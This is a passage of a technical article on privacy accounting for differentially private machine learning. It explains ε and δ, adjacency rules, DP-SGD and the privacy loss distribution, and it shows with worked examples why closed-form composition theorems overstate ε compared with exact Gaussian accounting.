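# Closed-form (ε, δ) bounds and privacy-loss-distribution accounting in differentially private machine learning

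## Differential privacy, noisy training and the work of a privacy accountant

A procedure that publishes a result computed from personal data is differentially private if the result would have nearly the same probability distribution with or without any one person's record. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 for database queries, such as the average bill in a table of hospital admissions. Machine learning has since adopted it, treating a whole training run as the query and the trained model as the published result. The worry is that models memorise pieces of their training data, which an outsider can then extract.

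A model that learned nothing from its data would be perfectly private but useless, so differential privacy allows each person's data to make a small difference to the result and limits that difference. Two numbers, ε and δ, specify the limit and together form the training run's privacy budget. Engineers calculate the budget from the run's settings, not by inspecting the finished model. The procedure they use is called a privacy accountant, and two accountants can give very different budgets for the same run.

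### What ε and δ allow

Let M be a randomised procedure (the literature says "mechanism"), and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the randomness inside M. D and D′ can swap places, so the bound works in both directions.

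Leaving δ aside, one record can make an outcome at most e^ε times as likely, which is about 2.7 times at ε = 1, 7.4 times at ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 times at ε = 8. When ε and δ are both 0, the output does not depend on the data. Because the bound is exponential in ε, even modest constant factors in ε matter, as Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) point out at the start of *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), practitioners typically keep ε below 1 for simple statistics and accept values up to about 10 in deep learning.

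The number δ is an allowance for events that break the ratio bound. In the worst case, a mechanism can satisfy the definition and still have probability δ, for each record in the data, of producing an output that could not occur without that record, which reveals to anyone who sees it that the record was there. With n records, an attacker can expect to expose δn of them, so Ponomareva and colleagues repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n. The Gaussian noise used in training avoids this worst case. For any smaller positive δ, the guarantee still holds with some larger ε, so one mechanism satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs and a stated budget is a single point on it.

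The guarantee in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) holds against an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters, and may even control all the training data except the one record being protected.

### Which datasets count as adjacent

"Differ in one record" can mean several things, and machine-learning work uses three adjacency rules:

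- **Add or remove:** D′ is D with one record put in or taken out.
- **Replace:** D′ is D with one record exchanged for any other record.
- **Zero out:** D′ is D with one record exchanged for a blank, which keeps its place in the dataset but contributes a gradient of zero to training.

The same training run gets a different ε depending on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Ponomareva and colleagues explain this with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding, removing or zeroing out a number changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2. With the same noise, the larger change is easier to detect. They treat add-or-remove and zero-out guarantees as equivalent in meaning, and a replacement guarantee at the same ε as roughly twice as strong.

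Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism that is (ε, δ)-private under add-or-remove is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private under replacement (Steinke, 2022, *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*). For example, a budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ becomes ε = 4 and δ ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. This conversion holds for any mechanism, but for noisy training, an accountant that computes the replacement case directly usually gives a smaller bound.

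Add-or-remove adjacency matches the choice a person faces when deciding whether to opt out of training, but it makes the two datasets different sizes, which complicates the analysis. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) recommends zero-out adjacency because it keeps the sizes equal and the meaning of the privacy guarantee almost the same.

In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice between add-or-remove and replacement accounting matters. They built a dataset in which one record always produced a gradient of the largest permitted size, then replaced it with a record whose gradient pointed the opposite way. Across 25,000 simulated runs of 500 steps each, they checked how reliably an attacker could tell which of the two records was in the data. The measured leakage exceeded the ε that add-or-remove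 accounting gives for those settings and came close to the ε from replacement accounting. This does not refute the add-or-remove guarantee, which concerns whether a record was present. But anyone who wants to hide a label or another attribute of a person known to be in the data needs the replacement figure. Pradhan and colleagues point out that most libraries, including the widely used Opacus, assume add-or-remove.

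What counts as a record is a separate choice, and it can be one training example or everything one user contributed. For VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and two copies of the same sequence count as two records (VaultGemma Team, *VaultGemma*, 2025).

### From Gaussian noise to a training step

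The standard way to hide a record is to add noise on the scale of what that record could change. The sensitivity of a calculation is the furthest its result can move between adjacent datasets. If f has sensitivity Δ, the Gaussian mechanism publishes

f(D) + N(0, σ²Δ²),

that is, the true answer plus a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σΔ. So σ measures the noise in units of the sensitivity. For one use of the mechanism and ε below 1, a classical result guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy whenever σ is at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵ that is about 4.84/ε, so ε = 0.5 calls for a σ of roughly 9.7. Here δ cannot be zero. Far out in the tail of the bell curve lie outputs that are any number of times likelier under one dataset than under the other, though they hardly ever occur.

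Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model through many small corrections. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each (which shows how the parameters would have to change to fit that example better), averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters. An unusual example can have an enormous gradient, so the sensitivity of this calculation has no useful bound. DP-SGD, the private version, imposes one. In the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it, a single step goes as follows:

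1. Draw a batch. Each of the N training examples enters it independently, with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch and clip it, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Gradients of length C or less stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, qN, and move the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the result.

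The run repeats this T times. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so clipping, summing and adding noise together form a Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ. If one example is instead replaced by another, the sum can change by up to 2C, and the same noise gives an effective multiplier of only σ/2. Drawing batches at random adds protection, because an example outside the batch has no influence on that step and the attacker does not know which batches it was in. The amount of added protection depends on exactly how the software draws its batches.

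The update causes no further privacy loss, because any calculation that uses only the noisy sum, without going back to the data, preserves the guarantee. Such a calculation is called post-processing. An engineer can therefore replace the plain update with a more elaborate optimiser such as Adam and report the same privacy budget.

VaultGemma's training used a noise multiplier of about 0.614, an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and 100,000 steps. The noise in any one direction was smaller than the largest contribution a single sequence could make, so one step alone would protect a sequence poorly if that sequence were certain to be in the batch. The stated budget of ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ depends on each sequence entering very few of the batches, and on an accountant that factors this in.

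### What goes into an accountant and what comes out

An accountant for DP-SGD computes ε from the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T, and the δ that the engineer is prepared to accept. It does not need the clipping bound C, because the noise scales with C, or the content of the data, because the guarantee has to hold for every dataset. Model size and learning rate are not inputs either. The accountant also assumes a particular adjacency rule and way of drawing batches, which are easy to overlook because they are not inputs.

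Engineers often run the calculation in reverse, fixing ε and solving for the noise. For instance, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) used the Opacus library to compute the noise level from a target ε, a δ of 10⁻⁵, the number of passes through the data and the sampling scheme.

The privacy loss from one training step is fairly easy to analyse, but losses accumulate over T steps. Steinke gives the example of an employer who regularly receives a count of employees getting prenatal care. A single count doesn't reveal who they are, but if the count rises on the day a new employee starts work, the employer can infer that the new employee is one of them. Composition is the combined privacy loss from several computations on the same data, and a privacy accountant needs a rule for calculating it.

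In DP-SGD the composition is adaptive, meaning that later computations depend on the results of earlier ones. Step 500, for example, computes its gradients at parameters determined by the noisy sums of the previous 499 steps. The usual composition rules still apply as they would to independent steps, provided that each step's guarantee holds for every possible value of the earlier outputs. Clipping and noise meet this requirement because, wherever the parameters happen to be, clipping limits an example's influence to C and the added noise has standard deviation σC. The resulting bound holds even if an attacker sees the noisy sum from every step. The final model is post-processing of those sums, so it can leak no more than they do.

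The simplest rule is to add the privacy parameters, so T steps that are each (ε₀, δ₀)-private are together (Tε₀, Tδ₀)-private. This is often good enough for a handful of database queries, but private training runs take from 1,000 to 300,000 steps. Even if each step has an ε₀ of only 0.01, the total is 10 after 1,000 steps, 1,000 after 100,000 and 3,000 after 300,000. A total of 10 already permits a probability ratio of about 22,000, and the two larger totals give no useful guarantee. More careful analyses give an ε that grows roughly with √T, because the losses of different steps partly cancel. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, √T is smaller than T by a factor of 32 at 1,000 steps and 548 at 300,000. Over a long run, the choice of rule can therefore affect the calculated ε more than any change the engineer makes to the noise.

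Abadi and colleagues compare two bounds for q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The strong composition theorem, then the best general formula, gives ε ≈ 9.34. Their moments accountant, which keeps more information about each step, gives ε ≈ 1.26. Under the definition of differential privacy, the first bound allows a record to make an outcome about 11,400 times more likely, and the second about 3.5 times.

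Both figures describe the same run. The weights of the model are identical, and an attacker who studies them learns exactly as much whichever accountant the engineer used. For a given δ and adjacency rule there is some smallest ε that truly holds for the run, and every valid accountant returns a number at or above it. So 9.34 and 1.26 do not contradict each other. The larger is a correct statement that happens to be far from the best available one. (An accountant whose assumptions do not match the run is another matter, since its number may be too low.)

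When the engineer fixes ε in advance, the choice of accountant affects the model by determining how much noise training needs. By a rough calculation, an engineer using only the strong composition theorem would have to raise σ from 4 to about 24 to state ε = 1.26 for the run above. Adding six times the noise at every step seriously limits what the model can learn. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which presents Google's library for private training, describes the benefit of a tighter analysis as "free" utility, because the same algorithm can meet the same formal guarantee with less noise.

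Accountants fall into two broad families, which differ in what they record about each step. Closed-form composition rules reduce each step to a pair (ε₀, δ₀) and combine the T pairs with a short formula that works for any mechanism with those parameters. Numerical accountants keep a probability distribution of each step's privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is with a given record than without it. They combine the T distributions by computer, commonly with a fast Fourier transform, and then compute ε. Rényi accountants, which descend from the moments accountant, sit between the two, since they add up moments of the privacy loss and convert the total to (ε, δ). Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, calls the numerical methods "lossless" because their final conversion to (ε, δ) does not loosen the bound, and notes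 that Opacus and JAX-Privacy include both Rényi and lossless accountants. The closed-form rules need almost no input and can be checked by hand. The lossless methods need software and, for each step, a pair of distributions at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs on any two adjacent datasets.

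## What a single (ε, δ) pair leaves out

A closed-form rule summarizes each training step's privacy loss distribution as a single pair (ε₀, δ₀), which loses most of the accuracy.

### The privacy loss as a random variable

Take two adjacent datasets D and D′. Let P be the distribution of the mechanism's output on D, and Q its distribution on D′. When the mechanism runs on D and produces the output y, the privacy loss is

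L = ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

A loss of 0 means y is equally likely under both datasets, so an attacker learns nothing from it. A loss of 2 means y is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under D as under D′. A negative loss makes the wrong dataset look more likely. Since y is random, L is random too. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no test for telling D from D′ beats comparing L with a threshold. For this reason, Steinke treats the distribution of L as capturing essentially everything about how distinguishable the two datasets are.

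The pairs (ε, δ) follow from this distribution in a few lines. For a given ε, the smallest δ that satisfies the definition is the largest value that P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) takes over all sets S of outputs. To make that difference as large as possible, put into S every output with P(y) > e^ε · Q(y) and leave out the rest. These are the outputs whose loss exceeds ε. Each of them contributes

P(y) − e^ε · Q(y) = P(y) · (1 − e^(ε−L)),

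and adding up the contributions gives an average over the outputs of the mechanism on D:

δ(ε) = E[(1 − e^(ε−L))₊].

Here (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A mechanism's guarantee at each ε is the largest such value over all ordered pairs of adjacent datasets. The resulting function δ(ε) is the privacy curve.

In this average, losses up to ε contribute nothing. A loss of ε + 0.1 contributes about 10% of its probability, a loss of ε + 1 about 63%, and an infinite loss all of it. So δ(ε) is generally smaller than the probability that the loss exceeds ε. Older analyses of Gaussian noise proved (ε, δ)-differential privacy by showing that L reaches ε with probability at most δ. Balle and Wang (2018) point out in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Under Gaussian noise, L is positive at least half the time,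 however large the noise, so the older test can never certify ε = 0 with a δ below 1/2. But when the sensitivity is 1, σ = 1/(2δ) achieves (0, δ)-differential privacy, so σ = 50 is enough for the pair (0, 0.01).

### One Gaussian step, many valid pairs

Suppose a Gaussian mechanism has sensitivity 1, and the true answer is 1 on D and 0 on D′. The logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves at y works out to (2y − 1)/(2σ²), a straight-line function of y. Since y is Gaussian, L is Gaussian as well, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². Putting this distribution into the formula for δ(ε) gives

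δ(ε) = Φ(−εσ + 1/(2σ)) − e^ε · Φ(−εσ − 1/(2σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. The first term is the probability, under D, of the outputs with a loss above ε. The second is e^ε times the probability of the same outputs under D′.

Balle and Wang proved that the curve is exact, meaning that the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ) if and only if δ is at least the curve's value at ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical rule gives σ ≈ 9.7, but σ ≈ 7.0 is enough under the exact curve.

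With σ = 1 the curve runs through these points:

| ε | Smallest valid δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.0209 |
| 3 | 0.00154 |
| 4 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

All seven pairs are equally correct descriptions of the same noisy answer. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that people by custom report the ε that goes with one small δ.

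The full curve δ(ε) and the distribution of the privacy loss determine each other. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) shows how to recover the distribution from the curve, with the probability density of the loss at a value t given by δ″(t) − δ′(t). A single (ε, δ) pair fixes only one average over the distribution, and many different distributions share that average.

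Two mechanisms can therefore satisfy the same (ε, δ) pair and protect people differently. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) describes two mechanisms that both satisfy (2, 0.08) but give an attacker different chances of success. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compares training configurations with the same stated ε and finds that their curves of ε against δ cross. Configurations with more steps have a lower ε at small δ and a higher ε at large δ. When two curves cross, it remains an open problem which configuration protects better.

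### The worst mechanism with the same pair

Suppose that all anyone knows about a mechanism is that it satisfies (3, 0.00154). How revealing could it be?

Consider a mechanism that answers the question "is this record in the data?" With probability δ it gives the true answer in a form that leaves no doubt. Otherwise it uses randomized response, a technique for asking sensitive survey questions: it gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). This is leaky randomized response. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, write it as a mechanism with four outcomes. For ε = 3 and δ = 0.00154 they are:

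| Outcome | Probability with the record | Probability without it | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly present | δ = 0.0015 | 0 | +∞ |
| Probably present | (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε) = 0.951 | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) = 0.047 | +3 |
| Probably absent | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) = 0.047 | (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε) = 0.951 | −3 |
| Certainly absent | 0 | δ = 0.0015 | −∞ |

The Gaussian mechanism with σ = 1 satisfies the same pair, and this is the smallest δ it can satisfy at ε = 3. But its loss is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so it lies between −0.5 and 1.5 about two-thirds of the time and is never infinite. The loss exceeds 3 in only 0.62% of cases, whereas leaky randomized response has a loss of 3 or more in 95% of cases. Most of the Gaussian losses above 3 are only slightly above it, and δ gives such losses little weight. On average they count for a quarter of their probability,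 which gives a δ of 0.154%.

The two privacy curves are far apart away from ε = 3. At ε = 2, the Gaussian mechanism has a δ of 0.021 and leaky randomized response has a δ of 0.60. At ε = 5, the Gaussian δ is only 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, but the δ for leaky randomized response is still 0.00154 because no increase in ε makes up for an outright disclosure.

No mechanism that satisfies the pair can have a higher curve than this at any ε. The reason lies in the shapes that privacy curves can take, which *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) sets out. Plotted against e^ε, a privacy curve never rises, and it is convex, so it never goes above the straight line between two of its points. Beyond ε = 3, then, the curve can at most stay flat at 0.00154. To the left of that point a second limit applies. The guarantee also holds with D and D′ swapped, and this caps the curve at ε = −3 (the formula for δ(ε) makes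 sense for negative ε too). Between the two caps, convexity keeps the curve on or below the straight line that joins them. Leaky randomized response follows both limits exactly. In the formula that Chourasia, Javaid and Sikdar (2024), in *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy*, give for it, the curve at any t between −ε and ε is

1 − (1 − δ)(e^t + 1)/(e^ε + 1),

which is indeed a straight line in e^t.

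Kairouz and colleagues reach the same conclusion by simulation. On any two adjacent datasets, one can imitate a mechanism that satisfies (ε, δ) by running leaky randomized response and then drawing an output from a distribution that depends only on which of the four outcomes came up. To imitate a Gaussian step, one would draw the outcome and then draw the noisy value from that outcome's distribution. Someone who sees the outcome knows at least as much as someone who sees only the noisy value.

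A composition rule that takes only (ε₀, δ₀) as input cannot distinguish the Gaussian mechanism from leaky randomized response. Its bound must hold for both, so it has to allow for leaky randomized response at each of the T steps. Better mathematics cannot remove this limit, because it comes from the information in the input. Even the optimal composition theorem, the best possible rule for pairs, returns the budget of T rounds of leaky randomized response.

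### Composing the two by hand

When two steps use independent noise, the probabilities of their outputs multiply, so their privacy losses add. For leaky randomized response with the pair above, there are few enough cases to list. After two steps the total loss is:

- +6 with probability 0.905,
- 0 with probability 0.090, when one true and one false answer cancel,
- −6 with probability 0.002,
- infinite with probability 0.003.

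For the Gaussian mechanism, the sum is even easier to compute, because a sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian. When σ = 1, the total loss over T steps has mean T/2 and variance T. A single Gaussian step with σ = 1/√T has the same loss distribution, so that step's exact curve gives the budget for all T steps.

Suppose the total δ may be 0.01. That is much too large for a real training run, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The smallest valid ε is then:

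| Steps | Gaussian mechanism, σ = 1 | Leaky randomized response, (3, 0.00154) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 5.99 |
| 3 | 4.90 | 8.99 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 12.00 |

After four steps, the ε computed from the pair is double the true one, which raises the probability ratio in the definition of differential privacy from about 400 to about 163,000. The losses explain the gap. Four rounds of leaky randomized response produce a total loss of 12 or more in 82% of cases, whereas four Gaussian steps do so about three times in ten million.

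The right-hand column grows by almost exactly 3 per step because randomized response with ε = 3 gives the true answer 20 times out of 21, so gains and losses rarely cancel. Real training steps usually have a much smaller ε₀. At ε₀ = 0.1 the true answer comes up only 52.5% of the time, so gains and losses cancel often, and the total for leaky randomized response also grows roughly with √T. It still stays above the Gaussian total. Chourasia and colleagues compare the leading terms for T Gaussian steps. For a total of δ, the exact ε grows like √(T · ln(1/δ)). If a rule composes a pair with that same δ for every step, the best ε it can give grows like √T · ln(1/δ), and the total δ is T + 1 times as large. They find that at equal total δ, the rule's ε is larger than the exact one by a factor of order √ln(T/δ), which is about 4 for 1,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, ignoring constants.

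### Which pair should one choose?

A Gaussian step satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, but according to Gopi and colleagues, picking a better pair does not avoid the problem. When several Gaussian mechanisms are composed, any choice of pair for each one gives a suboptimal result.

In the example of four steps with σ = 1 and a total δ of 0.01, suppose each step is described by its pair at ε₀ = 2, where δ₀ is 0.0209. The chance of an outright disclosure in at least one step is then 1 − (1 − 0.0209)⁴ ≈ 0.081, so no total ε can meet the limit on δ. The pairs at ε₀ = 3, 4 and 5 give total ε values of 12, 16 and 20. The best choice is ε₀ ≈ 2.83, where the four δ₀ use up the total δ exactly, but this still gives a total ε of about 11.3, compared with the true value of 6.

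The best pair also depends on the length of the run. Over 1,000 steps with the same total δ, each step can have a δ₀ of only about 10⁻⁵, which raises ε₀ to about 4.4. Each step still has the same noise and loss distribution, but the rule now treats it as a randomized response that gives the true answer almost 99% of the time.

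## Closed-form composition theorems and where they lose

### Basic composition

If each of T steps is (ε₀, δ₀)-private, the whole run is (Tε₀, Tδ₀)-private. The proof for δ₀ = 0 uses the independence of the noise across steps, which makes the probability of a sequence of outputs a product of T factors. Changing one record multiplies each factor by at most e^ε₀, and so the product by at most e^(Tε₀). If the steps have different parameters, the ε values and the δ values are summed separately.

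No one can improve on this rule while keeping δ at zero. Steinke shows why with T counts, each published with Laplace noise, which follows a two-sided exponential distribution and keeps the privacy loss of each answer between −ε₀ and ε₀. Suppose one person's record adds 1 to every count. If the noise is positive in all T answers, each answer has a loss of exactly ε₀ and the total is Tε₀. This happens with probability 2^(−T), about one in a thousand for 10 counts and one in 10³⁰ for 100, but a guarantee with δ = 0 must still cover it.

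Kairouz and colleagues point out that some mechanisms with a positive δ₀ also need the full Tε₀ if the total δ must stay at exactly Tδ₀. A slightly larger δ lets the analyst ignore the rarest runs, which can make ε much smaller.

### Advanced composition

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan worked out how much smaller in 2010. Their theorem goes by the name of advanced composition, or strong composition, and it is the rule behind the figure of 9.34 that Abadi and colleagues set against their own 1.26. For any δ′ > 0, T steps that are each (ε₀, δ₀)-private have a total δ of Tδ₀ + δ′ and a total ε of

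ε₀√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε₀(e^ε₀ − 1).

After first accounting for δ₀, the proof treats the total privacy loss as a random walk with a slight upward drift. With probability 1 − δ₀, a step behaves like a mechanism whose loss always lies between −ε₀ and ε₀. Otherwise anything may happen, including outright disclosure. The probability of at least one such failure in T steps is at most Tδ₀, which is added to the total δ.

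The drift comes from the average loss of the remaining, well-behaved part. That average must be well below ε₀. A loss of ε₀ every time would make every output e^ε₀ times as likely under one dataset as under the other, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Steinke uses this to bound the average by ε₀²/2, which at ε₀ = 0.05 is 0.00125, a fortieth of ε₀. The original proof used a bound of ε₀(e^ε₀ − 1), roughly twice as large, which produces the second term of the formula.

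The first term covers the fluctuations around the drift. Each loss lies within ±ε₀, so the sum of T losses has a standard deviation of at most ε₀√T. The first term is √(2 ln(1/δ′)) times this limit, and the total exceeds the drift by more than this term with probability at most δ′. The central limit theorem suggests such a bound but cannot prove it, because its error is of order 1/√T, which is around 0.01 at 10,000 steps, while the target δ is 10⁻⁵. Steinke's version of the proof bounds the average of e^(tL) in each step by exp(ε₀²t(t + 1)/2), for every t ≥ 0. These bounds multiply across steps. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, then converts the product into a bound on the probability of a large total. The bound on each step holds whatever the earlier outputs were, so the theorem also covers adaptive procedures such as DP-SGD.

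Advanced composition sometimes gives a larger ε than adding up the per-step ε₀. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, it needs at least 24 steps to give a smaller one, however small ε₀ is. In its original form, it never does so once ε₀ reaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because its second term alone is then at least Tε₀, the total from addition. Later statements of the theorem take the smaller of the two results.

A better composition theorem can reduce the factor in front of √T, but it cannot remove the growth with √T. Steinke proves that any (ε, δ)-private mechanism that publishes a large number T of averages over the same people must, on some dataset, make an error per average that grows like √T, until the answers are worthless. The argument barely depends on the definition of privacy, and it corresponds to practical attacks that test whether a person's record was in the data.

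### The best rule for identical pairs

Kairouz and colleagues found the exact overall privacy guarantee for T steps that each satisfy the same (ε, δ) guarantee. It equals the guarantee for T rounds of leaky randomized response, the most revealing mechanism that satisfies (ε, δ).

T rounds are easy to add up because only the number of true answers matters. If ℓ of the T answers are true, the total loss is (2ℓ − T)ε₀, and ℓ follows a binomial distribution. Murtagh and Vadhan (2016), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, put the theorem in a form that an engineer can use directly. For a given total δ, the budget is the smallest ε ≥ 0 for which

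(1 + e^ε₀)^(−T) · Σ_ℓ C(T, ℓ) · (e^(ℓε₀) − e^ε · e^((T−ℓ)ε₀))₊ ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 − δ₀)^T.

Here ℓ runs from 0 to T, and C(T, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ of the T rounds. The left side is the average of (1 − e^(ε−L))₊ for T rounds in which none discloses the record outright. The right side is the part of δ that remains after allowing for the chance, 1 − (1 − δ₀)^T, that at least one round does.

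The original statement gives valid (ε, δ) pairs at ε = Tε₀, (T − 2)ε₀, (T − 4)ε₀ and so on, and the inequality above covers the values in between. Chourasia and colleagues also derived a continuous curve, using the Laplace transform of the privacy loss distribution. Their results agree with those of Google's and Microsoft's numerical accountants.

A sum of binomial terms is awkward in a proof, so Kairouz and colleagues also supply a simpler upper bound:

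ε = Tε₀(e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) + ε₀√(2T ln(1/δ′)).

The first term is the exact average loss of T rounds of randomized response, and for small ε₀ it is about half the drift term in advanced composition. A variant with a different logarithm improves on this bound only when ε₀√T is below 1. In Murtagh and Vadhan's comparisons, the exact theorem gives an ε 30–40% lower than advanced composition and about 20% lower than a simplified bound of Kairouz and colleagues.

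### Steps with different pairs

Different steps can have different (ε, δ) pairs. An engineer may change the noise or the batch size partway through training, and a data archive may publish a mean with one ε and a histogram with another. The simpler bound still holds, with the sums of the ε and δ values over all steps replacing Tε and Tδ.

Exact answers are much harder to compute when the pairs differ. Identical pairs give only T + 1 possible totals, but with different pairs each of the 2^T combinations of true and false answers can have its own total. Murtagh and Vadhan's exact formula adds up a term for each combination, which means about 10¹⁵ terms for 50 steps.

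"The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy" proves that computing the exact budget is #P-complete when the composed mechanisms have different privacy parameters. This makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. Computer scientists consider an efficient method for such counting very unlikely to exist, so there is almost certainly no simple closed formula for the exact budget. The problem stays #P-complete even under strong privacy, when every δ is zero and the ε values add up to less than any fixed positive constant.

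The optimal ε can still be approximated. The hard part resembles knapsack counting, which means finding how many subsets of a list of weights have a total under a limit. Murtagh and Vadhan adapt Dyer's dynamic-programming method for approximating that count. The user picks an accuracy η, and the algorithm returns an ε that is never below the optimum, so the guarantee remains valid, and is at most η above the optimum for a slightly stricter δ of e^(−η/2)δ. If the average ε per step is fixed, the running time for T steps grows roughly like T³/η. They built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish from a sensitive dataset.

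Gaussian steps with different amounts of noise are easy to compose when one works with their privacy losses directly. If the noise multipliers are σ₁, …, σ_T, the run is equivalent to a single Gaussian step whose σ satisfies 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_T². If each step is instead replaced with an (ε, δ) pair, computing the optimal composed bound is #P-complete, and that bound is looser.

### Ten thousand Gaussian steps

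It is easiest to see how much worse the closed-form bounds are in an example without sampling, where every record is in every batch. A run of 10,000 Gaussian steps with σ = 100 is equivalent to one Gaussian step with σ = 100/√10,000 = 1. For a total δ of 10⁻⁵, the exact curve for that step gives ε ≈ 4.4.

Now suppose that a composition rule gets only a pair for each step, taken from the exact Gaussian curve at σ = 100.

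Basic composition can give each step a δ₀ of 10⁻⁵/10,000 = 10⁻⁹. The curve then requires ε₀ ≈ 0.0489, and the total is 489. The other rules have to hold back part of the total δ for the fluctuations, which makes δ₀ slightly smaller and ε₀ slightly larger. With the split chosen to give each rule close to its best result, the totals are:

| Rule | δ₀ per step | ε₀ per step | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
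| Basic composition | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0489 | 489 |
| Advanced composition | 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0495 | 50 |
| Simpler bound of Kairouz and colleagues | 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0498 | 37 |
| Optimal theorem | 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0498 | 34 |
| Exact Gaussian calculation | not needed | not needed | 4.4 |

Advanced composition reduces the total ε by nine-tenths compared with simple addition, and the optimal theorem reduces what remains by another third. The resulting ε of 34 is still nearly eight times the true value of 4.4. Under the definition of differential privacy, one record can make an outcome about 80 times as likely at ε = 4.4, and about 600 trillion times as likely at ε = 34.

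After 10,000 rounds of randomized response with ε₀ = 0.0498, the total loss is very nearly Gaussian, with a mean of 12.4 and a standard deviation of 5.0, and the optimal theorem's budget of about 34 is correct for that distribution. The total loss of the actual Gaussian steps has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. In both cases ε is roughly four standard deviations above the mean, so the gap between the two values of ε comes entirely from the difference between the distributions.

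The distributions differ because δ₀ is so small that the pair has to describe the far tail of a step's loss. The loss of one Gaussian step with σ = 100 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and exceeds 0.0489 about once in two million steps. Randomized response with the same pair has a loss of about +0.05 or −0.05 at every step. Its standard deviation is therefore five times as large, and its drift, which grows with the square of the standard deviation, is 25 times as large.

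The (ε, δ) pair makes a step with σ = 100 look like one with σ of about 20, and 10,000 Gaussian steps with σ = 20 have a true ε of about 33. The optimal theorem is already tight for such pairs, so no other theorem that uses only the pairs can close the gap. An engineer relying on that theorem alone would need nearly five times as much noise at every step to state ε = 4.4.

### A logarithm too many

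The example fits the growth rates that Chourasia and colleagues compare, in which composing pairs costs an extra logarithmic factor. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, make the same comparison with the noise level included. Leaving constants aside, advanced composition gives T answers with Gaussian noise a total ε of

√T · ln(1/δ)/σ, whereas the true value is √(T · ln(1/δ))/σ.

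At δ = 10⁻⁵, the extra factor √ln(1/δ) is about 3.4. The gap in the example is larger, partly because each step's δ₀ had to be more than 10,000 times smaller than the total δ and partly because these expressions omit the drift.

Steinke attributes the surplus to bounding the tail of the privacy loss distribution twice. Each bound introduces a factor of √ln(1/δ). Expressing a Gaussian step as an (ε, δ) pair requires one bound, and composing the pairs requires another. One bound at the end is enough, which is why a Rényi accountant gets much closer to 4.4 on the same example.

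Kairouz and colleagues found the same loss in the paper that contains the optimal theorem. When they compose pairs, Gaussian noise needs a variance of order T · ln(1/δ) · ln(e + ε/δ)/ε² to meet a total budget of (ε, δ). Analysing the Gaussian steps directly removes the factor ln(1/δ), which at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 11.5 in the variance, or 3.4 in σ.

### Sampled batches

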